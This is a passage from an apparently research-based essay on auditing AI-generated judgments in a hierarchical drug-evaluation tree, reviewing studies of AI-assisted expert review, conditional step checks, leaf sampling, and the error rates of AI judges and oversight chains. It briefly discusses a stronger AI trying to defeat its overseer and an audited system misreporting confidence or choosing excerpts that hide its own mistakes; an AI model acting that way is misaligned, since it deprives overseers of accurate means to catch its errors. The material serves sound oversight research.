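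Still, the planted errors rarely misled the experts. Of the 312 ratings they could revise after seeing a planted error, only about 11 moved toward the error and away from the correct score. Committing to a score beforehand may have protected them, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

It is less clear how much the AI's unaltered scores helped. The experts' average error on these scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but this was measured against reference scores that a researcher had set after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own blind ratings. Nobody rescored the videos without AI help, so a second look alone could explain some of the improvement. Experts also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues take this as separate evidence of a benefit, but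 people who have read the same scores would tend to agree more even if the scores were wrong.

The AI caught at least one error that all 12 experts had missed. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. One expert said they didn't know enough biology to judge. Experts who are asked to judge first can still be shown such findings afterward.

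Another approach is to replace the AI's verdict with arguments for and against several answers. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 laypeople who had to decide which provision of German law a social media post violated. One group saw a single recommendation with a reason, another saw arguments about several provisions, and a third had no AI help. Each participant with AI help judged one illegal post that the AI got right and another that it got wrong.

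When the AI was wrong, 74% of the people who saw the arguments chose the right provision, even though the arguments still favored the wrong one. Only 46% of those who saw a recommendation chose correctly. When the AI was right, people who saw the recommendation did slightly better, at 87% against 82%, though that difference could be chance. People who saw the arguments also took longer, with a median of nearly four minutes per decision instead of about three and a half.

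If these percentages are accurate, the arguments give better results overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. When it is wrong less often, people would make fewer mistakes by following its recommendation. An auditor might still prefer the arguments, because missing a flaw usually does more harm than questioning a sound answer.

Arguments for several answers may work mainly by preventing deference. In this study and the first one by Recchia and colleagues, they helped more than a recommendation or an ordinary conversation with the model on questions the AI got wrong. Bridgers and colleagues compared opposing arguments with no help and found no significant difference, regardless of whether the fact-checker was right. People who read both sides may judge about as accurately as they would have alone. That is better than being misled, but it won't enable an expert to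 judge a node that was already too hard.

### How close these studies come to a high-level audit

| Study | Evaluators | Source of the help | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Mostly non-experts | The model under evaluation | Single questions with two possible answers |
| Bowman and colleagues | Non-experts | The model under evaluation | Exam and reading questions |
| Xu and colleagues | Laypeople | The model under evaluation | Single questions, some about deception |
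| Bridgers and colleagues | Crowd workers | A fact-checker trained for the task | Single sentences by Gemini |
| Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | The scoring system under evaluation | Qualities of whole videos |
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | An assistant that reviews court filings | Specific legal requirements |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Laypeople | Prepared AI advice with planted errors | The legal category of single posts |

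Most of these judgments resemble leaves or the nodes just above them. The court assistant uses a small tree, but a fixed rule combines the answers. A claim that fails any part of a requirement fails the requirement, so nobody has to weigh the parts against each other. *EduPanel* comes closest to a high-level audit because a score for how well a video explains something depends on the whole video, but the experts judged each quality separately and never had to combine them into one verdict.

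Help with a narrow question doesn't necessarily improve the broader judgment that depends on it. In the study of illegal posts, people who saw the arguments were better at choosing the right law, but they were no better than people without AI help at justifying their choice in writing or choosing a proportionate response. When the AI had suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of the people who saw the arguments chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those who saw a recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance.

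Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini split each question into subquestions. People answered the ones it was least confident about, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. This improved accuracy on some factual questions but not on any of the three sets of questions about deception. For example, when the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the subquestions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI was being deceptive, so people could answer them all correctly without addressing the original question.

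## What can experts check at a high node without AI help?

An expert who works without an AI assistant can't be misled by one. Fully verifying a high node without help is rarely practical, but a conditional check often is, because the material needed for it may fit on one page.

The page shows the node's question, the subquestions with their subanswers, and the audited system's answer. The expert does not open the report or the trials, and asks only whether the answer follows if all the subanswers are true. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of methods for judging AI reasoning, calls a step *grounded* if it is true to the evidence and *valid* if it follows from earlier steps. This conditional check tests whether the answer is valid, but not whether the subanswers are grounded.

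### Rules for judging one step

Some researchers in that survey count a step as valid if it doesn't contradict what came before. This is too lenient for an audit, because it would allow a step from "the drug lowers blood pressure" to "the drug is safe for decades".

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) used stricter rules that an auditor could copy. Their annotators read 2,598 AI responses to questions that take several facts to answer, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Each response was a numbered chain of steps followed by an answer. The annotators took the steps as true and judged whether they established the answer. They could draw inferences directly implied by the steps but couldn't fill gaps with facts from the source passages. They failed any chain with a missing premise or an unresolved alternative. Before seeing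 the answer, they also judged whether the steps addressed the question.

In one response, the steps correctly stated that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, but the answer named *Please Give* as the film with the older director. A reader can see the mistake without knowing anything about film. Fact-checking the steps would miss it, because every step is true. Chu and colleagues tried three automated tools that compare claims with the evidence, set to flag at most 5% of the reliable responses. The best tool caught only 11% of the responses in which every step was sound but the response as a whole still failed.

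Two annotators independently judged whether the answer followed in each response, and they agreed on 97.7% of the responses. This figure overstates their reliability because about 94% of the verdicts were passes. When one annotator judged that an answer didn't follow, the other agreed about 81% of the time. A second expert is therefore useful even for short and simple material.

A high node in the drug evaluation can be just as easy to check if the expert knows the field. A cardiologist needs no assistant to reject the liver node's conclusion about years of use, because it is based on a twelve-week trial.

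Answers at high nodes often contain several claims, and the expert should judge each one separately. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined human verdicts on AI-written summaries, which were supposed to count as faithful only if the source supported every sentence. Five AI judges rated the sentences one by one in four collections of summaries. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the human verdicts matched the average sentence rating more closely than the lowest one, which suggests that people passed summaries that were mostly right. An annotator then reread 78 sentences that all five AI judges had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and found 61 of them unsupported. The sample is too small and selective to show how often this happens, but an expert who gives one overall verdict on a five-sentence answer could easily pass an unsupported claim in the same way.

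### What a pass establishes

If the expert passes the step and is correct to do so, the node's answer is right as long as the subanswers are true and leave out nothing important. Suppose the cardiologist sees this page at the root of the drug evaluation.

| Subquestion | Subanswer |
|---|---|
| Does the drug work? | It prevents about 15 deaths per 1,000 patients. |
| Is it safe? | The trials show that it is safe for years of use. |
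| Is the dose right? | The report recommends the dose that the trials tested. |
| Were the trials sound? | They were randomized, and few patients dropped out. |
| Does the recommendation cover the right patients? | Most participants were over 65. |

The audited system has answered that the evidence supports recommending the drug to patients over 65. In a conditional check, the cardiologist takes the five subanswers as given, correctly judges that the answer follows from them, and passes the node.

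But the safety subanswer is false. The error at the liver node moved up to the safety node and then to the root. Patients would take this drug for years, so the evidence doesn't support the recommendation, and the cardiologist couldn't have discovered that from the page.

A conditional check at the liver node would have caught this error, but some errors pass every conditional check in the tree. Suppose one leaf states that no trial reported a case of liver failure, when the appendix to one trial lists two. The liver answer follows from that leaf, the safety answer from the liver answer, and the root from the safety answer. An expert could carry out all 31 conditional checks perfectly and still miss the error, because only full verification of that leaf would expose it.

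If each of the five subanswers has an independent 5% chance of being false, there is a 23% chance that at least one is false. Approving the root answer on the condition that the subanswers are true does not reduce that chance.

In one real case from medicine, several systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials, concluded that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19. According to *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, which describes a planned method for spotting untrustworthy trials, some of the pooled trials later appeared to be partly or wholly fabricated. A spreadsheet that supposedly held the data from one trial contained repeating blocks. Once researchers excluded these trials, the evidence no longer showed a clear benefit.

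The step from the trial results to the conclusion could have been flawless, and comparing the reviews with the published trials wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it was in the published figures. In response, Jack Lawrence, Kyle Sheldrick and colleagues proposed that reviews exclude any trial that doesn't share its data on individual patients (Medical Xpress, 2021).

Asking for the data may be useful even before anyone analyzes it. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient-level data for 68 submitted trials. For six of the trials, researchers then reported errors in their own manuscripts, with no other prompting.

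The responses that Chu and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how reliable a pass is when some premises are false. Overall, 19% of the answers were wrong. A response passed if its steps addressed the question and established the answer, and 8.7% of the 2,285 that passed were wrong. A pass therefore cut the risk of a wrong answer by about half, but 199 of the 484 wrong answers (41%) still passed. At least one step lacked support in 371 of the responses that passed. A fail was much more informative, since 91% of the answers that failed were wrong.

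These figures probably overstate how well the method would check current systems. The three models were small, and they often reasoned correctly but then gave an answer that didn't match their reasoning. A stronger model should make fewer errors of that kind, so a larger share of its errors would be in the premises, where a conditional check can't find them.

Even if every step passes, the root answer may also fail to follow from the leaves because experts at different nodes interpret the same word differently. The safety node's answer might call the drug "safe", meaning that it causes no more serious side effects than existing heart drugs, while an expert at the root might take "safe" to mean that serious side effects are almost unknown. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines this problem in arguments that people assemble from separate AI studies. The paper accepts that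 a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but notes that this assumes the links connect. It proposes writing out what each link claims in a fixed set of fields and comparing those fields wherever two links are supposed to join. In the drug evaluation, every subanswer about safety could state the dose, the patients, the length of treatment and the comparison drug.

### Judging summaries without reading the book

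Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Jan Leike, used judgments of this kind to train versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, most of them novels, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They described the method as a form of recursive reward modeling.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized every passage, then combined 10 to 13 of these summaries into one that covered more of the book, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two. Above the leaves, they judged a summary only against the model-written summaries directly beneath it, not against the part of the book it was meant to cover.

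A labeler needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to write a summary. At every level of the tree, a labeler could write one summary or make three comparisons in about 10 to 15 minutes, less than a fiftieth of that time.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book in full and rated summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, but the model's summaries were on average significantly worse than those written by people.

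The whole-book ratings were also significantly lower than the ratings for any single step. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because errors from every level end up in the final summary. A labeler who sees only the summaries beneath the final one can't detect most of those errors. Even if those summaries are bad, the final one may summarize them very well and deserve a high rating under the task's rules. The people who had read the books noticed, for example, that one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned the presidency.

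In one error, from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model saw only a short passage in which someone asks a character for "their hand", and it wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but a labeler one level up would have had to treat the proposal as a fact. A book summary can also miss a theme even if every step was reasonable, because a theme such as resentment may build through dozens of small details that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

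Bad subanswers also made the steps harder to judge. Labelers agreed with each other less often when they found the input summaries less coherent. So a conditional check still depends somewhat on the quality of the subanswers, even though it takes them as true.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues say they would have preferred the labeler to judge the summary as a summary of the book itself, using the lower summaries as help and going back to the text when they were confusing or contradicted each other. They thought this might have kept some errors from accumulating. They chose the simpler version because their models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

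Current models can take in a whole novel, so the first of those obstacles has largely gone. Letting an auditor open the source is a sensible compromise between a conditional check and full verification, but it helps only if the auditor notices something odd enough to look up. A false claim that a Jane Austen novel contains a particular marriage proposal would seem plausible, so the auditor would have no reason to check it.

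### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2020 the research organization Ought tested whether people who each saw only one step of an argument could collectively tell a true claim from a false one. The experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used Roger Ebert's movie reviews. One person read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and short quotations. Someone else who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

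The judges hadn't read the review. Those at the top of a tree assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated the chance that the root claim was true. Other judges saw a single subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

Ought could use 49 of the 51 trees, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Without any supporting argument, the judges performed at chance. With trees two levels deep, the method accepted 10 of the true claims (a recall of 0.42) and one of the false ones, so 91% of the claims it accepted were true (a precision of 0.91).

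The precision is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only eleven accepted claims and Ought fitted the rule for passing a step after seeing the data. Under that rule, a step passed if roughly the most skeptical judge gave it more than a 23% chance. When Ought instead used the judgment a quarter of the way up from the most skeptical and set the threshold at 50%, precision fell to 0.60.

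If one root answer in ten has a flaw, as in the earlier example, a pass under the fitted rule would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1%, but the rule would also wrongly flag 58% of sound answers. A pass under the other rule would lower the chance only to about 7%. Anyone who uses such a method needs to choose the rule on one set of trees and test it on another.

Ought did not consider two-level trees meaningfully better than one-level trees, so the experiment doesn't show that more decomposition helps. The people who wrote the claims also worked for Ought and chose ones that suited small trees. The mistakes are still informative. Nine false claims passed under the 50% rule, and in eight of them the judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Ought also blamed overly complex steps in eight of the nine.

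One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a movie's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the movie made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the movie spread, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer cared about the movie's artistic treatment of history. A careful reader could have rejected this step using only the claim and its subclaims, but the subclaims were so similar to the claim that the judges missed the gap.

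Judges accepted other false claims because they never saw the context that disproved them. One claim described a group of activists in a film as high-school students, and the quotations the judges saw called them "kids" and "brats". Only the full review made it clear that the activists were immature adults, so the judges could not have found the error by reading more carefully.

### Noticing what is missing

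People are generally bad at noticing that they lack information. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people a hypothetical scenario, with some receiving only about half the information the others had. People with partial information tend to assume it is enough. Likewise, the cardiologist who sees five relevant subanswers about a drug may not ask whether there should have been six.

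Before reading the subquestions, the expert can list what the answer should depend on. A cardiologist's list would probably include interactions with other heart drugs, which the five subquestions leave out. The list comes from the expert's own knowledge, so it doesn't depend on the audited system, but it won't reveal a surprising fact buried in one of the trials.

Greater skill can't make up for a fact the checker doesn't have. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this by having AI judges look for errors in AI-written text with and without its source. On one collection of claims, the best judge without the source scored 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source scored 0.775. In one case, a system answered that its sources didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price per square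 foot. The answer sounded properly cautious, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts.

Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge kept 98% of its recall, the share of real errors it found, when it saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims. An expert could therefore strengthen a conditional check by reading a few excerpts alongside the subanswers, but 11% of a 300-page report is still 33 pages. Somebody also has to choose the excerpts, and if the audited system does it, it may leave out the same passage it missed when it answered the question.

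### When the step is too technical

Sometimes the page is complete and the expert still can't judge the step. For example, the subanswers may describe a statistical correction for patients who dropped out, and the node's answer may be that the correction makes the trial trustworthy. A program can check a step in a formal proof, but few steps in a drug evaluation are part of one. A cardiologist who doesn't understand the correction should record that they couldn't judge the node, though it may be tempting to record a pass. On most steps in Ought's experiment, judges on average gave even false claims a better than 50% chance of being true.

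The expert could pass the node to a statistician, but a higher node may depend on more than any one specialist understands. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist to rule out wrong answers instead of finding the right one. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem isn't the heart.

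Their method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the auditor picks one of the specialists at random and asks only whether the option in that person's field is correct. A yes gives the right answer. A no rules out one wrong option, and the auditor can check whether the AI had chosen it. If there are *K* options, and *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the option ruled out, the estimate of its accuracy is

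accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The formula works because choosing the specialist at random makes each wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the AI answers wrongly, the probability that it picked the ruled-out option is therefore 1/(K − 1).

Suppose the audited system has judged, at 200 nodes across many drug evaluations, whether a drug is most likely to harm the heart, liver, kidneys or lungs, and a specialist has ruled out one organ at each node. The system had chosen the ruled-out organ at 16 nodes, so *q* is 184/200, or 0.92, and the system's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76. With four options, the specialists catch about a third of the wrong answers, so 16 caught errors suggest about 48 in total, or 24% of the 200 answers.

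The estimate's standard error here is almost 6 percentage points, compared with 3 if the auditor knew the right answer to all 200 questions. To match that precision, the auditor would need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is 3.6 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time.

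The results of Yin and colleagues fit this pattern. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, "not this one" answers gave an estimated accuracy of 69%, close to the 70% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, the estimates were 11% from "not this one" answers and 19% from ordinary labels.

The researchers generated the answers in these tests from existing answer keys, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. An error of one percentage point in *q* becomes an error of three points in accuracy with four options and fifteen points with sixteen.

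The method is also much more informative about an AI's average accuracy than about a particular node. If the hepatologist rules out the liver and the audited system had answered "liver", the hepatologist has found a flaw without knowing the right answer. If the system had answered "kidneys", the hepatologist has learned little, because two-thirds of wrong answers would also have passed this check.

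The root of the drug evaluation doesn't fit this format because it asks a yes-or-no question that doesn't fall within any single field. Yin and colleagues suggest recasting some open-ended problems. When software fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in that component. A hospital could ask each specialist whether anything in their field rules out the recommendation. A yes from the toxicologist would be a good reason to reject the root answer. If everyone says no, the recommendation could still be wrong, because several harms that are acceptable on their own can together outweigh a modest benefit.

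## How far up the tree does full verification near the leaves carry?

Conditional checks take the leaf answers as given, so someone still has to verify the leaves. An expert can do this without AI help. A sample of verified leaves shows how often the audited system's leaf answers are flawed. If the assistant has judged the same leaves, the sample also shows how often the assistant misses flaws experts found. Neither figure depends on trusting an AI, but both apply to leaf answers rather than the root answer that a hospital will act on.

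### What a clean sample shows

Suppose experts verify 300 leaves, drawn at random from many drug evaluations by the same system, and find no flaws. If the true flaw rate were 1%, they would see 300 clean leaves only about 5% of the time. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of clean leaves.

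If 1% of leaves are flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that a 125-leaf tree has at least one flawed leaf is 1 − 0.99¹²⁵, or 72%. Many of these flaws would be harmless, such as an enzyme figure that is off by a tenth of a percentage point, but a missed case of liver failure could change the recommendation.

If every leaf matters and the experts want to keep this chance to 5%, the flaw rate must be at most about 0.04%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 7,500 audits that find no flaws. If one audit finds a flaw, the number needed rises to almost 12,000.

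Those 7,500 leaves equal 60 whole trees, so an expert who cares about one evaluation should verify all 125 of its leaves, because checking only 60 of them will miss a lone flaw 52% of the time. A large sample makes sense for a developer who wants assurance about hundreds of evaluations, as long as future evaluations resemble the ones in the sample.

Redundancy can make the same flaw rate much less worrying. Suppose the five leaves under each node overlap enough that the node's answer fails only if two or more of them are flawed. At a flaw rate of 1%, the chance that any of the 25 nodes just above the leaves fails is only 2.4%. But five leaves that all rely on the same trial provide little redundancy, because one error in the trial can affect all of them.

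Flaws can also come in clusters, for example when the audited system misreads a table that supplies all five leaves under a node. If 1% of leaves are flawed but the flaws always come five at a time, only 22% of trees have any. But clustering makes it easier to draw a misleading sample. Experts might save time by verifying all five leaves under each node, but their 300 leaves would then provide only 60 independent observations. The limit on the flaw rate would rise to about 5%, and the chance of a flawed tree could again be as high as 71%. Drawing each leaf from a different node avoids this problem.

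The audited system's stated confidence can help experts choose a sample, even if nobody trusts it. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped models' answers to exam questions by the models' own confidence, then simulated having experts check a random sample from each group to estimate accuracy. The models were often badly overconfident, but this didn't bias the estimates, because confidence determined only which group an answer belonged to. A system that misreported its confidence could make the estimate less precise but couldn't shift it in its own favor.

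Matching each group's share of the checks to its share of the answers improved precision modestly. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, while an ordinary random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Giving every group the same number of checks raised the error to 4.6 points because it used too many checks on groups with few answers.

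### Adding the conditional checks

The audited system can still combine correct leaf answers badly, but the expert can guard against this with conditional checks at all 31 higher nodes. If every leaf answer is true, every step is valid and the subquestions leave out nothing important, then the 25 answers directly above the leaves must be true, and so must the five above those and the root answer.

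At fifteen minutes per node, verifying 125 leaves and checking the steps at the 31 higher nodes would take 39 hours. The expert would also need to be very accurate on the steps. If the expert misses an invalid step at 1% of the higher nodes, 27% of trees will contain at least one missed error. Reducing that share to 5% would require a miss rate below 0.17% per node.

The expert still needs an assistant for steps that are too technical. Flaws that experts have found without help provide a way to test such an assistant.

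### Testing the assistant on known flaws

Suppose experts have found 50 flawed leaves, and the assistant missed five of them when it checked the leaves without seeing the experts' verdicts. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. With the 10% prior chance of a flaw and the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the chance of a flaw after a pass could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.5%, even if the assistant does as well at that node as it did on the leaves.

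Collecting 50 real flaws to test an assistant also takes a lot of expert work. At a flaw rate of 1%, experts would have to verify about 5,000 leaves, and a better audited system would require even more.

Planting flaws takes much less effort. An expert can change 3.4% to 4.3% in seconds and check whether the assistant flags the error. But planted flaws may be easier to catch than the ones the audited system produces on its own.

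Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found large differences of this kind between the errors of different models. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge the solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong math solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't merely due to the models failing on different problems.

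Weaker models tended to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. In the earlier example, a pass from a judge that catches 68% of flaws lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 3.6%. If the judge catches only 17%, a pass lowers it to 8.8%. An expert who tested the assistant on an older system's errors could therefore trust a pass far more than they should.

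A test can also go out of date when the developer updates the audited system. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from weaker models. All nine judges, built from three models and three training methods, did worse on stronger models' answers to math problems, losing 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points of accuracy. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy by up to 7.6 points. The judges also did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, so an assistant trained on old audits needs testing on new evaluations as well as new systems.

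Measuring the assistant's consistency can't replace these tests. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against reading a reliability coefficient, a measure of internal consistency, as a measure of a judge's accuracy. Errors that cluster can even raise the coefficient. To learn how often an assistant accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, an auditor has to check its verdicts on answers already known to be right or wrong.

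### Can the assistant reduce the experts' work?

Once experts know the assistant's error rates, it could judge thousands of leaves and they could correct the result. The correction is

flaw rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the assistant flags 6% of all leaves, including 80% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones. The estimated flaw rate is then (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3%, so most of the flags are false alarms.

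The experts still have to measure the error rates, which can take more work than auditing the leaves directly. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings of a judge with a model under evaluation. The assisted method needed fewer human labels than direct auditing in only six pairings on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, where questions include images. The calculation even favored the assisted method, because it assumed unlimited AI verdicts and left out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the error rates.

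The assisted method did best when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, cutting the number of human labels by about 31%. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, Claude's verdicts were right 84% of the time, yet the method needed four times as many human labels as direct auditing. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge could accept nearly every answer and still appear accurate.

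These comparisons treat the human labels as correct. Choi and colleagues also show how to correct for human error, but judging the assistant against fallible humans requires assuming *conditional independence*, which means that the humans' errors are unrelated to the assistant's, both among answers that are truly right and among answers that are truly wrong. This assumption could easily fail in an expert audit, since a plausible mistake may fool both the expert and the assistant. Suppose there are 100 flaws. The expert misses 10, and the assistant misses the same 10 and another 10. The assistant missed 10 of the 90 flaws the expert knows about, so its miss rate appears to be 11% when it is really 20%.

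*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the evaluated model's failure rate together, using a small human-labeled sample to keep the judge's estimated error rates within plausible ranges. On real data, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

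This is useful when experts can verify only a few dozen leaves, but Shen and colleagues also prove that fixing the error rates at wrong values causes a bias that more data won't remove. When flaws are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. In the example above, if an assistant flags 6% of leaves and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the flaw rate is 1.3%. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, the flaw rate is 2.6%, and with 6% it is zero. Running the assistant on more leaves wouldn't show which false-alarm rate is correct.

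Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a more general limit. They consider experts who want an unbiased estimate of how often a model is right. The experts label a random sample of its answers, and an AI judge gives a right-or-wrong verdict on as many answers as they like. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels, then even the best method needs at least

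(1 − ρ²) × the number of expert labels needed without the judge

If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge then can't reduce the number of expert labels by more than half, no matter how many verdicts it gives, because it makes mistakes at least as often as the model does and the experts need labels to measure those mistakes.

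The actual saving can be much smaller. Suppose 5% of the audited system's answers are flawed, and an assistant catches half of these flaws and raises one false alarm for each flaw it catches. The assistant and the audited system are then both right 95% of the time, and ρ² is 0.22. An audit that would need 1,000 expert labels without the assistant would still need about 780 with it. When Dorner and colleagues tested real models' right-or-wrong verdicts on exam questions, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

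A judge that makes far fewer errors than the evaluated model can save more labels. If it makes a quarter as many errors, the theoretical limit is an eightfold reduction. A judge could be that accurate when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, but Leike and colleagues don't assume this for yes-or-no questions, and the root of the drug evaluation is a yes-or-no question. The limit also applies only to estimating an average. An assistant that points to a real flaw at the root has helped the expert, even if its judgments correlate poorly with the truth overall.

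### Carrying trust up one level at a time

Leike and colleagues suggest that trust could build up through an argument like *mathematical induction*, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that each case implies the next. If training each agent with a trustworthy assistant produces another trustworthy agent, and errors don't accumulate without limit, the whole series can be trusted. In an audit, the first case would be the leaves, where experts need no help. An assistant that passed its tests at one level would then help them audit the next.

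An audit, unlike a mathematical induction, loses some reliability at each step. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a chain of ten steps has about a 60% chance.

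Engels and colleagues estimated the chances of successful oversight from four games in which a stronger AI tried to defeat its overseer. With a large gap in ability between the first overseer and the final system, the highest chance of success was 51.7%, in a debate game where a judge who guessed would succeed half the time. In the other three games, it was between 9% and 14%. An audited system that makes honest mistakes should be easier to oversee than one trying to defeat its overseer. Engels and colleagues also found that dividing a large gap into several smaller steps sometimes improved the overall chance of success, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them.

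A simple model of the drug tree shows when errors stay bounded. Suppose 1% of leaf answers are wrong, and each wrong subanswer has a 50% chance of making the answer above it wrong. The audited system also makes a new error at 1% of the higher nodes. The table shows the share of wrong answers at each level under different checks, assuming someone corrects every error a check finds.

| Checks at the higher nodes | Leaves | Just above the leaves | Just below the root | Root |
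|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3.5% | 9.3% | 22% |
| Perfect conditional checks | 1% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Checks that catch 70% of all wrong answers, including inherited ones | 1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Perfect conditional checks remove every new error, but errors from the leaves still spread upward, as they did in the book summaries. Imperfect checks do much better if they can also catch inherited errors. Leike and colleagues similarly propose training agents to look for earlier mistakes and counteract them.

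Redundancy could also keep errors bounded. If a wrong subanswer has only a 10% chance of making the answer above it wrong, then with perfect conditional checks, the share of wrong answers falls from 1% at the leaves to 0.1% at the root. With five subanswers per node, the share shrinks at each level up the tree when this chance is below 20%. Experts could estimate this chance by changing one subanswer at a time and checking whether the conclusion would still hold.

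### Do easy tests predict performance on hard questions?

The induction argument also assumes that an assistant that does well at one level will do well at the next. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) gave some early reason for optimism. In that work, researchers trained evaluator models on easy problems, then used them to select or reward solutions to harder ones. But according to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), the evidence is mixed. Some studies found that training on easy examples prepares a model for hard problems almost as well as training on hard ones, while others found that hard examples work better. Many of these studies also divided problems only into broad groups such as easy and hard.

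The study by Zhou and colleagues is more relevant to audits because it measured how well models judge answers to problems of varying difficulty. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. As problems got harder, the judges rejected correct answers more often, but their ability to catch wrong ones didn't consistently rise or fall. A low miss rate on easy questions may therefore carry over to hard ones, but a low false-alarm rate probably won't.

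The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one under review, so a judge that got the problem wrong could reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of the rejections of correct answers involved this kind of mistake.

False alarms are a serious problem at a high node. Suppose an assistant catches 80% of flaws at every level, but wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers on easy nodes and 40% on hard ones. If 10% of answers are flawed, an answer that passes on a hard node has only a 3.6% chance of being flawed. But 82% of the assistant's objections on hard nodes would be false, compared with 36% on easy ones, and the expert asked for help because the hard node was too difficult to judge alone.

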